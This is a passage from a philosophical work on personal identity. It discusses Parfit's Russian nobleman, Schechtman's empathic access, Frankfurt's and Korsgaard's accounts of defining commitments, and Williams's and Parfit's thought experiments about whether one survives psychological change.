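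Parfit does not say that the landowner is numerically a different man, and his own criterion implies that he isn't. The ideals faded over years, from normal causes, while each day overlapped with the next, and there is only one landowner. Parfit treats another case the same way, that of a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit suggests that the old man may no longer deserve to be punished. He accepts the objection that it was just as much the old man's crime, but replies that this doesn't settle what the old man deserves.

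He also does not say that the wife must still consider herself bound. He first told the story in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where he said that his view of identity makes such moral claims more plausible but does not entail them.

The caution was wise, because the story is inconsistent if we accept the young man's claim that the later landowner is someone else. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, shows that the young man would have to be dead for the purposes of the promise but alive for the purposes of property and marriage. He would have signed away another man's inheritance, although Parfit himself finds it plausible that people can bind only themselves. The wife's marriage vows lasted until her husband's death, so if he has died she is a widow, but the document gives the veto to his wife. And if twenty years can turn her husband into a new self, they may have done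 the same to her, in which case she is no longer the woman who promised.

Beck also points out that much of the husband is left. He has lost his socialism but not all his memories, projects and traits of character, and his wife made her promise to her husband, "not only to the socialist aspect of him".

### Weighing the ideals

If every link counts equally, the landowner has lost very little. If he had ten features and lost only one, his ideals, nine-tenths of the links would remain. Anyone who thinks he has barely survived must give ideals more weight than other features, and Parfit says in a note that some links should count for more.

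If the nine other features have a weight of 1 each and the ideals a weight of 11, the total is 20. Losing only the ideals leaves 9/20, or 45 per cent. In general, if the other features have a combined weight of *n* and the ideals a weight of *w*, the share that remains is *n*/(*n* + *w*). This is below half only if *w* is greater than *n*, so the ideals must outweigh everything else put together, including his loves, his languages, his sense of humour and every memory he has.

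Even with these weights, how fast the ideals go makes a great difference. If the Russian wakes up one morning without them, the links with the day before fall below half. (Parfit says only that half is enough, not that anything less is too little.) But suppose the ideals lose one unit of weight a year for eleven years. Each year he then keeps at least nine-tenths of what was left the year before, and the chain holds. The landowner at the end is continuous with the young socialist and is therefore the same man. With these weights, a sudden conversion looks fatal, but the slow corruption that the young man feared does no harm to his survival.

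We can also reach the figure of 9/20 without any weights. Suppose we count his socialism as eleven separate beliefs, such as that the land belongs to those who work it, that rents are theft, and that his father was a tyrant. With the nine other features, that again makes twenty, of which nine survive. Nothing in the Russian's mind settles whether he has one ideal or eleven beliefs, so a count of links means little until someone explains why we should count one way rather than another.

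Parfit's preference for links that distinguish one person from another doesn't justify giving the Russian's ideals so much weight. Thousands of the Russian's contemporaries had the same ideals, while the way he hums as he shaves may be unique to him.

A more promising idea is that ideals shape the rest of a person. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* tries to rank the kinds of link by how much they do this, without what it calls "quantitative pseudo-precision". Bare memory ranks last. Someone who acquired all of Churchill's memories but stayed timid and bored by politics would not be Churchill. Ordinary beliefs, such as an opinion about a television comedian, rank only a little higher because they are often short-lived and affect little else. Dispositions count for more because they last and influence how other people treat us, which in turn influences what we come to believe. Some beliefs,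 notably religions and ideologies, are also profound, but they come with values, desires and habits of feeling.

This is a sensible account of why losing one's ideals is usually a great change, but the ideals' influence on other features gives us no reason to weight them at 11 when they go alone. If losing his socialism also changes the Russian's friendships, habits and plans, we have already counted those losses, and giving the ideals extra weight would count them twice. If his friendships, habits and plans stay the same, they depended on his ideals less than we supposed.

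The young man regards his ideals as essential to him, and perhaps that makes them so. Savage (2020), in *What Matters in Survival*, imagines someone who values her lucky left big toe so highly that she believes losing it would kill her. If what matters in survival depended only on what people value, as much would be at stake for her as for a patient who asks doctors not to resuscitate him if he can no longer look after himself. Savage thinks this must be wrong and that some constraint has to rule it out.

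It is also unclear whose opinion counts. The young socialist gives his ideals a weight of 11, so by his reckoning 9/20 of him is left. The landowner, looking back, gives them a weight of 1 and finds that 9/10 is left. They may both be right about how much they care, but they can't both be right about whether one man has existed all along, because if the landowner is the young man, then the young man is the landowner. So a person's own weights can measure how much she would mind a loss, but they can't determine whether she survives it unless something besides her own opinion makes a commitment essential. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard have each argued that some commitments are essential in this way.

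### Two continuities

Schechtman (2004), in *Personality and persistence*, has a deeper objection than that the weights are arbitrary. She thinks that theories like Parfit's lump together two things that may give conflicting answers. Beck, in *Going Narrative*, published in 2008, sets out her argument with long quotations before attacking it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Continuity of consciousness is the access that a person has to her past through memory. Continuity of personality is the persistence of her character, values and commitments.
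2. A person can have either without the other. Someone with amnesia may keep his personality, and the Russian remembers his youth perfectly well but has lost the commitments he had then.
3. Each kind of break seems to threaten survival, so a theory that asks for "psychological continuity" gives no clear answer when a person has only one of them.
4. Each kind also depends partly on the other. The richest form of access to one's past requires some stability of personality, and many of the traits that matter most depend on memories of one's own life.
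5. A theory that merely adds up links has no way to represent this dependence, so we need a different account of survival.

To support the fourth step, Schechtman tells the Russian's story with different endings. He might discover that his comrades are corrupt, or that the peasants would use his wealth in ways that kept them in subjection. He might come to think that his youthful socialism was a naive response to real injustice. In each case he keeps the land, as the corrupted landowner does, but he still sympathises with his old values and feels their force, even though other considerations now outweigh them. The corrupted landowner remembers having had those values but no longer feels any sympathy for them.

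In Schechtman's terms, the reasonable Russian has empathic access and the corrupted one lacks it. Empathic access requires remembering one's earlier outlook from the inside and still having some sympathy for it. She had introduced the idea in *Empathic access* (2001), where she said that both continuity and narrative theories of identity had overlooked it. She thinks a change of heart is a development of the self when the person has this access, but that the self is lost when greed or some other outside force causes the change and leaves no sympathy for the earlier outlook.

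The test detects a difference that a count of links misses. Both landowners have dropped the same ideal and may have kept all the same other features, in which case they get the same score, 9/10 or 9/20 depending on the weights. Yet the young man would surely regard them differently. When Parfit first published the story, the young man spoke only of "his later self", and the word "corrupted" appeared eleven years later. Without that word, we don't know whether the older man has sold out or reconsidered.

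The test depends on both how a change came about and whether the person still has some sympathy for their old values, and a change can meet one criterion without the other. A landowner may be thoroughly corrupted by money, an outside influence, and still weep over his old pamphlets while he goes on collecting rents. A man who grew up among bigots may reason his way out of their views and have no sympathy left for them. If sympathy is what counts, the man who overcame his bigotry has lost himself and the landowner hasn't. It would be strange if people could survive being corrupted more easily than becoming much better.

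Schechtman also holds that some personality traits, which she calls specific, depend on memory. Suppose the Russian loses his intention to give away the land because he has lost his memory. If he has kept only generic traits, such as cheerfulness or a quick temper, she doubts he would expect to survive. If he still sides with ordinary working people, distrusts landlords and factory owners, and follows politics, he might think he would survive with little damage. She holds that these specific traits make sense only as part of a particular biography. That is probably true of how people usually acquire such traits, but less clearly true of what it takes to keep them. Clive Wearing's love for his wife outlasted nearly all his memories of his own life.

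### Survival as a life that goes on

Schechtman proposes that we ask whether a person's life continues, rather than look for a relation between a person at one time and a person at another. A person survives if her life goes on, survives partially if her capacity to live it is diminished, and does not survive if it definitively ends. So whether people survive total amnesia, division into two, or a move to another body has no general answer, because it depends on what the change does to the particular life.

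In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she had argued that people make themselves who they are by being able to fit their actions into a story of their lives, and her 2004 account remains close to this. In *Staying Alive* (2014), she ties identity less closely to storytelling. In an interview, *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she explains the book's comparison of a person's identity to a piece of music, which unfolds over time and has a structure even if nobody narrates it.

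Ruth and her sister go to the same Mass. Ruth's faith shapes how she spends her mornings, whom she sees, what she gives away and how she thinks about her death. Her sister goes for the singing. If both stop believing, Ruth may not know how to go on, while her sister can sing in a choir instead. If we only count links, each has lost one belief. Schechtman's account explains, without relying on Ruth's feelings about the loss, why she has lost more. It also addresses the lucky toe example. Whatever the toe's owner believes beforehand, she will find after losing it that she can live much the same life.

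It is harder to see how this could be an account of whether Ruth still exists. Numerical identity does not come in degrees, so a woman can't be partly the same woman as Ruth in that sense. If Ruth's capacity to live her life falls by half when she loses her faith, it is natural to say that the person having a hard time is still Ruth. "Partial survival" makes better sense as a description of how much of what she valued in her life is still open to her.

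### The case against the verdict

Beck's main complaint is that the Russian's story doesn't establish Schechtman's claim that a person must keep his personality to survive. Schechtman would need a case in which it would be absurd to insist that someone had survived losing his personality, and this isn't one. Parfit says only that the young man's plea seems natural and that his wife "might" think herself still bound, so she could also think the opposite. The young man's expectation that he won't survive doesn't help Schechtman, since people can be wrong about what they will survive.

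Beck thinks the alternative endings have the same fault. At most, they show that a character might reasonably be more or less hopeful about his prospects, depending on which traits he expects to keep. This does not show that any trait is necessary for survival.

He also rejects the link between sympathy and a rich awareness of one's past. He cringes when he thinks of things he did at sixteen. He would not cringe if he didn't see those actions as his own, or if he still sympathised with the values behind them. So his awareness of them is rich because he lacks that sympathy.

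Schechtman could reply that Beck has more empathic access than he admits. Perhaps he cringes because he can still feel how much he wanted to impress everyone, whereas a man who had only been told about it would hardly react. That seems right about cringing, but it weakens her test. If empathic access means being able to recall from the inside what it was like to hold a value, the corrupted landowner may well have it. He may remember how his heart beat at the meetings and find it comic. If it means still feeling some pull from the value, Beck has lost his sixteen-year-old self, and everyone who has wholly repudiated a value has lost the self who held it. The test doesn't separate people who are still there from people who are gone on either reading.

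Beck is less convincing about amnesia. Schechtman had said that a psychological theorist must accept an amnesiac Russian with an "inexplicable" desire to give money to peasants as the same person as before, because the earlier man had a similar desire. Beck correctly answers that similarity is not enough. The later desire must exist because of the earlier one, and an inexplicable desire has no such cause. But he also says that, on the psychological view, an amnesiac who keeps only general traits does not survive, while the Russian who loses his ideals but remembers everything does. His own point about causes counts against the claim about the amnesiac. If the amnesiac is stubborn because he was stubborn before, his stubbornness is as good a link as a memory would be. How many links survival requires is a further question, but a trait can be a link even if it is general.

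He also argues that the two continuities can hardly conflict if they depend on each other. This argument is too hasty, because Schechtman claims only that the richest sort of memory depends on personality. Ordinary memory can survive a change of values, as the corrupted landowner's does, so a theory that requires both continuities must still account for cases where a person has only one.

Beck first criticised Parfit's example of the Russian in 1989, when he rejected theories of Parfit's kind. He later accepted such theories and, he says, felt increasingly guilty about the criticism, until he decided it had been right. He now thinks Parfit should never have used the example, because Parfit's theory depends on a chain of causes and the Russian's chain is intact.

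### One landowner

Beck is right on the question of existence. The landowner has the young man's body and working brain and is psychologically continuous with him, and nothing in the story suggests that a soul has moved. So all four families of theories imply that he is the young man. Someone who denied this would have to hold that a person can't outlive his ideals even if they fade gradually and for ordinary reasons, and nothing in the arithmetic, the weights or the test of sympathy supports that.

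Schechtman is right that how the Russian nobleman lost his ideals matters, and it matters most to his wife. If he wants to keep the land because he has learned that the peasants would be worse off with it, he is applying the concern that moved him at twenty to facts he didn't know then. His younger self would probably have agreed with him. If he wants to keep it because he has grown used to good wine, he has become the kind of man the promise was meant to guard against. He is still the man she married in either case, but she has reason to listen to him in the first and to be wary of him in the second.

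She can refuse him without believing that he has died. Parfit is right that we can love and be loyal to someone as he was during one part of his life, as when people stay fond of a friend because of what he was like at school. And even if her husband can release her from her promise not to consent, it doesn't follow that she must do as he asks. She could still refuse because she thinks that he was right the first time and that the peasants should have the land.

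## Commitments a person cannot give up and remain herself

Ruth can't make a commitment essential to her existence just by regarding it as essential. But perhaps some commitments are essential because of how they bind her will. Suppose she had her daughter at nineteen, with no husband and hardly any money, and concluded after weeks of thought that the baby would have a better life with adoptive parents. On the day of the adoption, she finds that she can't bring herself to sign the form and give her daughter up, though nobody is stopping her and she still thinks adoption would be best for the child.

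The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that limits like this one make up a person's essence. If he was right, some of the losses on Ruth's list might end her existence after all.

### How caring limits the will

Wanting something is different from caring about it. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, gives the example of an idle wish to flick away a crumb, which a person would not mind losing. When we care about something, we want to go on wanting it. If the desire fades, we feel that we have neglected something, and we try to revive it. Ruth would not mind if she stopped wanting a cup of tea, but she would be alarmed to find that she no longer much wanted to see her daughter.

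Frankfurt treats love as a kind of caring. A lover cares about what she loves for its own sake and would not accept a substitute, so another baby, just as charming, would not console Ruth. A lover also cannot start or stop loving by deciding to. People can love ideals and traditions as well as other people, so Ruth's faith and her sense of right and wrong may count as loves too.

Loves and other deep concerns make some acts unthinkable. David Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but he thinks that anyone who had it would be crazy. Even a man who weighed the two outcomes and decided to spare the world would have something wrong with him, because he would have treated destroying it as a real option. Someone may discover such a limit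 by surprise, when he judges that he ought to do something and then finds, "when the chips are down", that he can't go through with it.

But people are also unable to do things because of phobias and addictions, and Frankfurt does not think that these define anyone. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, reprints an essay from 2001 that sets out how Frankfurt tells the two apart. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

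1. There is an act that a person cannot bring herself to will. Ruth cannot sign the form, and a woman with a phobia of lifts cannot step into one.
2. The person endorses the motive that stops her. The woman with the phobia would gladly be rid of her fear, but Ruth does not want to be rid of her love.
3. She cannot help endorsing it. If someone offered Ruth a pill that would make her willing to sign, she could not bring herself to take it.
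4. Limits that meet these conditions make up her essence as an individual, much as having three sides is part of the essence of a triangle.

Frankfurt calls a limit that meets the first three conditions a volitional necessity. In his essay *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, collected in a 1999 book, he distinguishes the necessities of love from those of prudence and duty. Ruth may have to catch the early bus if she wants to keep her job, and she may have to keep a promise because she made it. She has to keep her daughter because she loves her. Frankfurt says that even if love is irresistible, the lover is not its victim, because its power over him "is his own power".

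Frankfurt also argues that a person with no such limits would hardly be anyone in particular. *On the Necessity of Ideals* begins with the high value our culture places on giving people more and more options. Frankfurt thinks this can go too far and writes, in a passage Velleman quotes, "With total freedom, there can be no individual identity." If Ruth could bring herself to do anything, given some reason for it, her will would have no character of its own. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects this argument and defends the view that people can be free to care about different things without their choices becoming arbitrary or their wills empty.

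### Agamemnon at Aulis

In Greek legend, the goddess Artemis holds back the wind and keeps the fleet bound for Troy at Aulis until its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. In a footnote to *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, Frankfurt says that Agamemnon's love for his daughter conflicts with his love for his army, and that both loves define him equally. Whichever he sacrifices, he betrays himself. His will has lost its unity for good, so "there is a sense in which the person he had been no longer exists". Frankfurt adds that tragedies of this sort rarely have sequels, because the hero's story cannot continue.

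Velleman replies that Agamemnon's story does have a sequel, in which his wife, Clytemnestra, murders him when he comes home from the war. The legend would lose much of its power if the man she killed were not the man who had sacrificed their daughter.

Velleman is right that Agamemnon survives. If he had ceased to exist at Aulis, Clytemnestra would have taken her revenge on someone who had never harmed Iphigenia. A storyteller's use of one name for Agamemnon before and after the sacrifice is only weak evidence that he is the same man, but there is no good evidence that he isn't. His body, brain and memories all survive, and so does his wish to take Troy. Frankfurt wrote only that the earlier man was gone "in a sense", so he may not have meant to deny any of this. But if he didn't, Agamemnon's story can continue, and Frankfurt's explanation of why such tragedies lack sequels fails.

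The example is also a problem for step 1. Agamemnon did will his daughter's death, so his love cannot have made it impossible for him to will it. Kristinsson (2007) generalizes this objection in *Authenticity, Identity, and Fidelity to Self*. Frankfurt says that a person's essential characteristics are ones that he can't help having and that effectively determine what he wills. If they always do, nobody can act against his own essence, and self-betrayal is impossible.

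Frankfurt could answer that every course open to Agamemnon was unthinkable, since refusing the sacrifice meant abandoning the army, so he had to cross one of his limits. That is a fair description of a tragic choice, but it means that a person can cross a defining limit under enough pressure. Ruth, for example, might have signed the form if the baby would otherwise have starved. Frankfurt would need to say how much pressure a limit must withstand before it counts as part of someone's essence.

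Agamemnon also does not have to stop loving Iphigenia to kill her. He could have grieved for her all the way to Troy, keeping both of the loves that defined him and losing only the ability to be true to both.

### "I can't" and "it wouldn't be me"

Kristinsson objects mainly to step 4. He says that whether he can rid himself of a characteristic and whether he would be the same person without it "are simply two separate questions". Ruth may be unable to stop loving her daughter by any effort of will, but it doesn't follow that she would be someone else if she lost that love in some other way.

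People can also give up things they can't exist without. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends chooses to give up his life. So being unable to give something up is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be essential to one's existence. The word "cannot" changes meaning between the third step and the fourth. Ruth cannot will the act, whereas a four-sided figure cannot be a triangle whatever anyone wills.

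Frankfurt's own account gives another reason for doubt. He thinks all rational people share some volitional necessities. They can't help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with other people and escaping endless boredom. Ruth's neighbours have these concerns too, so the concerns can't be what makes her the particular person she is. Other volitional necessities are personal, like her love for her daughter. But Frankfurt says these depend on changeable conditions, and that even in a single person's life "love comes and it goes". If a person can live through the end of a love, that love was not necessary for her existence.

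Velleman complains that Frankfurt never gives a convincing example of someone who ceased to be the same person because of a change of heart, or any argument that this can happen. He suspects that we believe we have "motivational essences" because we would like to have them. People often fear their own mixed feelings. A mother who is furious with her screaming baby may fear that her anger could destroy her love, and she would find comfort in thinking that the love is a permanent part of her nature.

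Velleman supports this suspicion with one of Sigmund Freud's cases, the patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The patient disowned his hatred and told Freud that his thoughts of harm coming to his father were foreign to him. Freud traced the patient's illness to this attempt to keep the two feelings apart. Frankfurt similarly recommends that people with conflicting desires side firmly with one and treat the other as an outlaw. Velleman accepts that Frankfurt means a conscious rejection, whereas the Rat Man repressed his hatred. But he thinks it would have been healthier for the patient to admit that he felt both love and hatred.

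Velleman recognises that wanting something to be true doesn't make it false, but he worries that we have no other reason to believe in motivational essences. The wish may be less common than he supposes, because some people would be delighted to learn that their commitments were not part of their nature. His complaint about the lack of examples is stronger. He quotes one from the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who wrote that he was "essentially" a man of forty with ageing parents and two small sons. Velleman wonders whether Wolff still believed this in his sixties, when his parents had died and his sons had grown up. Even if Wolff meant that his love for his family was essential to him, which is more plausible than his age being essential, he could have become estranged from his parents and still have been the same man.

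### Violating an identity and outgrowing it

Christine Korsgaard also connects what a person cannot do with who she is, but she starts from the way people deliberate. Suppose Ruth lost her job because she refused when a manager told her to alter the notes of a birth that had gone wrong. She wanted to keep the job. Korsgaard (1992) argues in *The Sources of Normativity* that an animal simply acts on its desires, but a human being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, Ruth needs a principle for deciding what counts as a reason, and the principle she accepts will depend on how she thinks of herself.

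Korsgaard calls this conception of oneself a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Ruth has several, including midwife, mother and Catholic. They give her reasons to do some things and obligations not to do others. A midwife does not falsify the record of a birth, so if Ruth values herself as a midwife, she must refuse to do so.

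Some identities matter more to a person than others. Korsgaard cites the familiar remark "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" and argues that a person who violates her most important conceptions of herself loses her integrity and is no longer who she is. She can no longer think of herself in the way that made her life seem worth living, and so is "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". For Korsgaard, if a person would rather die than do something, her obligation not to do it is unconditional.

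This cannot mean that the act literally ends her existence. Suppose Ruth altered the notes, and that evening she can't look at herself in the mirror. Korsgaard says we punish ourselves with guilt and remorse when we fail to do what we think we ought to. Ruth can feel remorse only for something she did herself. If altering the notes had ended her existence, the woman at the mirror would have nothing to feel remorse about. Ruth also couldn't be worse off than dead unless she still existed. The words "for all practical purposes" limit the claim to what Ruth can value and act on.

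Korsgaard is also talking about someone who violates an identity she still has. Ruth is ashamed of altering the notes because she still values herself as a midwife. When she retires, she gradually stops thinking of herself as one, but she doesn't betray anything. She might also outgrow her faith over ten years, without ever breaking its rules while she still believed. Korsgaard's argument doesn't imply that either change would be like dying.

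Carlsmith, in *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, finds a still more permissive view in Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution*. As he reads it, people can give up any of their practical identities, although they need at least one to act at all. If so, Korsgaard disagrees with Frankfurt about what makes a commitment binding. Frankfurt thinks that Ruth's love defines her because she can't decide to stop loving. For Korsgaard, Ruth could give up being a midwife, but as long as she values herself as one, she can't falsify the notes without damaging her integrity.

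Sometimes a person outgrows an identity by first acting against it. Kristinsson describes a gay teenager who grows up among people who condemn homosexuality. He sincerely comes to believe that it is evil and regards his own desires as urges that are "not really him". Suppose he eventually acts on them. He may feel that he has destroyed himself, but ten years later he may think it was the best thing he ever did. His despair would show how much his old identity had mattered to him, but not that the person who had it was gone.

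Velleman gives the example of fundamentalist Christian students who find a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatening to their identities. He thinks they risk losing a coherent conception of themselves. They would be confused about who they were for a while, and then they could form a new conception. If changing their minds would literally end their existence, self-preservation would give them a very strong reason to resist. Velleman allows that losing a self-conception may justify some resistance, but much less.

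Carlsmith imagines a young man from an atheist family who opens the Bible that his father keeps as a curiosity. A passage from Matthew strikes him, and he wonders whether he should become a Christian. He can't answer the question by appealing to his present identities, because he is asking whether to keep them. Carlsmith uses the example to argue that Korsgaard cannot explain what reasons someone could have for choosing between morally permissible identities. The example also makes it hard to believe that the young man's existence depends on his atheism, because he is asking how *he* should live and assumes that he will exist either way.

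### Needing some values and needing these ones

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a related claim in *What is Human Agency?* (1977) about evaluations that rank a person's desires and ways of life as higher or lower, noble or base, courageous or cowardly. Ruth makes such an evaluation when she thinks altering the notes would be cowardly, not just risky. In a passage that Kristinsson quotes, Taylor says that certain evaluations define our identity, and that "shorn of these we would cease to be ourselves". He explains that we would lose the possibility of being agents who evaluate, and would break down as persons.

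Kristinsson points out that Taylor's claim could mean two things. Taylor may mean that a person has to be able to make evaluations of this kind. Without that ability, Ruth would still prefer some things to others, but she could not think of any choice as shameful or admirable. Or he may mean that a person has to keep the particular evaluations she has now. In that case, Ruth could not survive coming to believe that the courage she admires is only stubbornness.

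Taylor's explanation supports only the claim about the ability to evaluate. If Ruth decides that she was stubborn, she is still evaluating, and may be doing it better than before. Even if she lost that ability altogether, we would need a further argument to show that she had ceased to exist, because she might still be Ruth without being a person in Taylor's full sense.

Ruth needs some values in order to evaluate anything, but it doesn't follow that there are particular values she has to keep. In the same way, she has to eat something to stay alive, but it doesn't follow that there is a particular food she has to eat. She can replace her values one at a time and have some throughout. If she lost them all overnight, she would have nothing with which to judge what to value next, and this may be the breakdown that Taylor had in mind. But the disaster would be having no values at all, and she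 could recover by acquiring different ones.

The same distinction applies to Frankfurt and Korsgaard. Frankfurt says that our caring about some things is "more constitutive of our essential nature" than what those things are. Korsgaard argues that nobody can reject the practical identity of a human being, an animal that needs some practical identity to act. Both claims are about what every agent needs, so they give us no reason to think that Ruth needs her faith, or even her love for her children, in order to exist.

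### The identity of an agent

Frankfurt and Korsgaard could best reply that they meant to explain only what makes Ruth the agent she is, which depends on what she acts for and what she will not do. On this reply, their critics have mistaken that for an account of whether she is the same object over time, which an observer might judge by keeping track of her body or brain.

Much of what Frankfurt and Korsgaard wrote fits this reply. Frankfurt says that the limits set by love define what we are "as active beings". In a passage that Velleman quotes, he warns that boredom threatens the self, and he distinguishes "the persistence of the self" from the life of the organism. Korsgaard says that a practical identity is not a theory about what someone is as a matter of scientific fact. When Ruth deliberates, it seems to her that she is something over and above her desires and chooses which of them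 to act on, though to an observer it may look as if her strongest desire wins. Korsgaard says that this is what it is like to be a reflective creature, and that it doesn't prove that a metaphysical self exists.

The reply helps with Kristinsson's objection. The fact that Ruth can't bring herself to give up her child is highly relevant to what sort of agent she is. The reply also explains why losing a deep commitment is different from losing a taste for strong tea. Ohta, in *Reasons and the form of practical identity*, builds on Bernard Williams's idea of practical necessity, the experience of finding that one must do something or cannot do it. Ohta argues that if a person lost certain engagements, she would also lose her "hold on reality". Ruth's love for her daughter affects which facts strike her as important and which courses of action occur to her at all. So when she sits in front of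 the adoption form, she can't treat a life without that love as one more option, because she would be relying on the love to compare her options.

But if this is what Frankfurt and Korsgaard meant, they have not shown that a person ceases to exist when she loses or betrays her deepest commitments. An agent's identity in their sense is more like a country's constitution than the country itself. A revolution can replace a monarchy with a republic, but the country still exists and usually still owes its old debts. Similarly, Agamemnon's will may never recover its unity after Aulis, but he is still the same man, and Clytemnestra can still hold him responsible for what he did there.

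Someone could insist that the agent is a separate thing, which really did cease to exist at Aulis. Then one agent would have ordered the sacrifice and another would have sailed to Troy in the same body. The second agent would have no reason to feel remorse for Iphigenia's death, since he didn't cause it. Frankfurt and Korsgaard can't accept this, because both think of betrayal as something a person does to herself, and Korsgaard thinks she then punishes herself for it. If Ruth had signed the adoption form, she might well have said for years afterwards that she was not herself that day, but she would still have been the person who signed it and who missed her daughter.

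## Basic mental capacities and the fear of future pain

The last item on Ruth's list is her ability to think. Some philosophers hold that a person can survive almost any other mental loss as long as she keeps a basic capacity like this one. Much of their evidence comes from how people fear pain. If Ruth learns that someone will be in agony tomorrow, and dreads the agony as her own, she seems to believe she will be there to feel it.

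### One set of events, told twice

In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) describes one set of events in two ways. In the first, two people, A and B, enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains, so that the person in A's body now has B's memories and character, and the person in B's body has A's. Before they go in, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, who should get which. Suppose A wants the money to go to the person in B's body, but the experimenter does the opposite. The person in B's body will remember making that choice, and will protest that he made it to avoid being tortured. It is natural to conclude that A and B have exchanged bodies, and that A chose wisely but was unlucky.

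In the second version, someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning, which is no comfort, because people can suffer things they have forgotten to expect. Then he says that you will have forgotten everything else as well, that you will have a new set of apparent memories, and finally that he will copy these from the brain of another living person. Williams thinks you would still fear the torture, and would also dread going mad first. These are the events of the first version described from A's side, but A now seems right to be terrified of the torture, even though he seemed wise before to let it happen to his old body.

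### Why the fear remains

Williams suggests that the fear rests on the principle that he can feel pain tomorrow whatever psychological state he is in, unless that state rules out pain, as unconsciousness does. By contrast, someone terrified of heights has much less reason to dread standing on a mountain if she will have lost her terror by the time she gets there. Ruth might dread meeting the manager who told her to alter the notes, but not if she will have forgotten him. A burn, however, will hurt her whether or not she remembers the manager or believes in God.

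Someone might object that the second version leaves out the most important fact, which is that A will wake up in B's body. Williams replies with a series of cases. In each, the experimenter tells A what he will do to him before the torture:

1. He will erase all of A's memories.
2. He will erase A's memories and change his character.
3. He will change A's character and give him fictitious memories that fit nobody's life.
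4. He will make the new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. He will copy them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
6. He will copy them from B's brain and give B the character and memories of A.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and Williams can't see where in the series A should stop fearing it. The fifth and sixth cases differ only in what happens to someone else. If A is in B's body in the sixth case, then the person in A's body is not A. But the person in A's body in the fifth case is exactly like that person, so he isn't A either, and nobody else in the fifth case has a better claim to be A. A would then have to have ceased to exist at some earlier point in the series. It would be odd if that happened between the third case and the fourth, just because A's false memories now matched a real person's life.

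Anyone who thinks that the core of a person is essential must say that A ceases to exist very early, perhaps in the second case. Suppose a torturer tells Ruth that he will erase her memories of the farm, her faith, her sense of right and wrong and her love for her children before he starts. If she could not survive these losses, the pain would be somebody else's. She could pity the woman who was going to feel it and stop being afraid for herself, but it is hard to imagine anyone finding this a comfort.

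In *Embodied Minds*, Oyowe (2009) objects that Williams's story begs the question because the torturer keeps saying "you", which assumes that the victim will still exist after the changes. Williams admits that the torturer isn't neutral, but Williams says he can follow the story at every step and would need some reason to think it wrong.

Parfit's version meets the objection better because the pain starts before the psychological changes. While he is conscious and in agony, a surgeon operating on him flips one switch that removes his memories, a second that makes him believe he is Napoleon, and a third that gives him Napoleon's character. The pain might absorb him so completely that he would notice none of this. The first two switches would affect only what he would say or seem to remember if the pain stopped and he could think. It is hard to believe that he would cease to exist halfway through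 the agony and a new person would feel the rest.

Parfit notices that the victim would still have short-term memories linking each moment of pain to the one before, so he adds a moment of unconsciousness to break these links. The gap makes it a little easier to think that one person has ended and another has begun. We need the gap only to argue against theories that count every psychological link. Nobody regards her memory of the last few seconds of pain as part of what makes her who she is, so Parfit's original version, without the gap, is enough to raise the difficulty for theories that count only the core.

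### Waking up in another body

Williams tentatively concludes that a selfish A should ask for the pain to go to the person in B's body, though he calls this choice risky. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, argues that the fear doesn't support that conclusion. He adds a third story, in which the torturer tells you that tomorrow you will wake up in a strange body with a different brain, your memories and character intact, and that he will torture you then. You would be afraid in this story too.

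The machine could be doing exactly the same thing in the second story, where you imagine staying with your body, and the third, where you imagine leaving it. If both stories are possible, the facts about bodies, brains and minds don't determine where you end up. Parfit calls this the simple view of personal identity. Ninan claims only that our first-person judgements support this view, not that it is true. He also notes that some philosophers, including Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler, think the conflict between Williams's two versions shows that such judgements are unreliable.

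Ninan's argument does not refute Williams's case against the core. If Ruth could lose her core and still be the one who suffers, her core is not essential to her. But the same method lets us imagine her waking up without her brain. Anyone who relies on the fear of future pain to show that Ruth can survive without her faith has to explain why it does not also show that she can survive without her brain.

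### Parfit's spectrum

Parfit replies to Williams differently. He first strengthens the argument by replacing the three switches with a very large number, each of which removes a few memories or slightly alters Parfit's character. He calls the resulting range of cases the Psychological Spectrum. At one end the surgeon does nothing, and at the other he flips every switch and produces someone wholly like Napoleon. No single switch seems important enough to end Parfit's existence, so he would seem to survive them all, even though he would have no psychological connection with the person at the far end.

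This argument resembles the one that a single grain of sand is a heap, because taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. We reject that argument because we know that "heap" is vague. Parfit thinks a defender of the psychological view can say that personal identity is vague too. The defender would say that he would survive in the first few cases and not in the last, and that in some cases in between, the question "Will that be me?" would have no answer. He could still know everything that was going to happen, because he would know exactly which psychological connections would hold.

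Williams had already explained why this is hard to accept. If I know that one of five people will be hurt, I can hope that it won't be me, because eventually it will turn out to be one of us. But if there is no fact about whether I will be the person in pain, it will never turn out to be me or not me, and I don't know what to expect. I can't expect to be partly in pain, since that person will feel all of it. Parfit agrees that this seems incredible, but argues that we have to accept it because of another range of cases, the Combined Spectrum. In each case surgeons replace more of his cells with different ones than in the case before, and at the far end they destroy his body and build an exact copy of Greta Garbo. Nobody thinks that Parfit would survive that. So either some tiny change makes the difference between life and death, or in some cases there is no answer to whether he would survive.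 He finds the second easier to believe.

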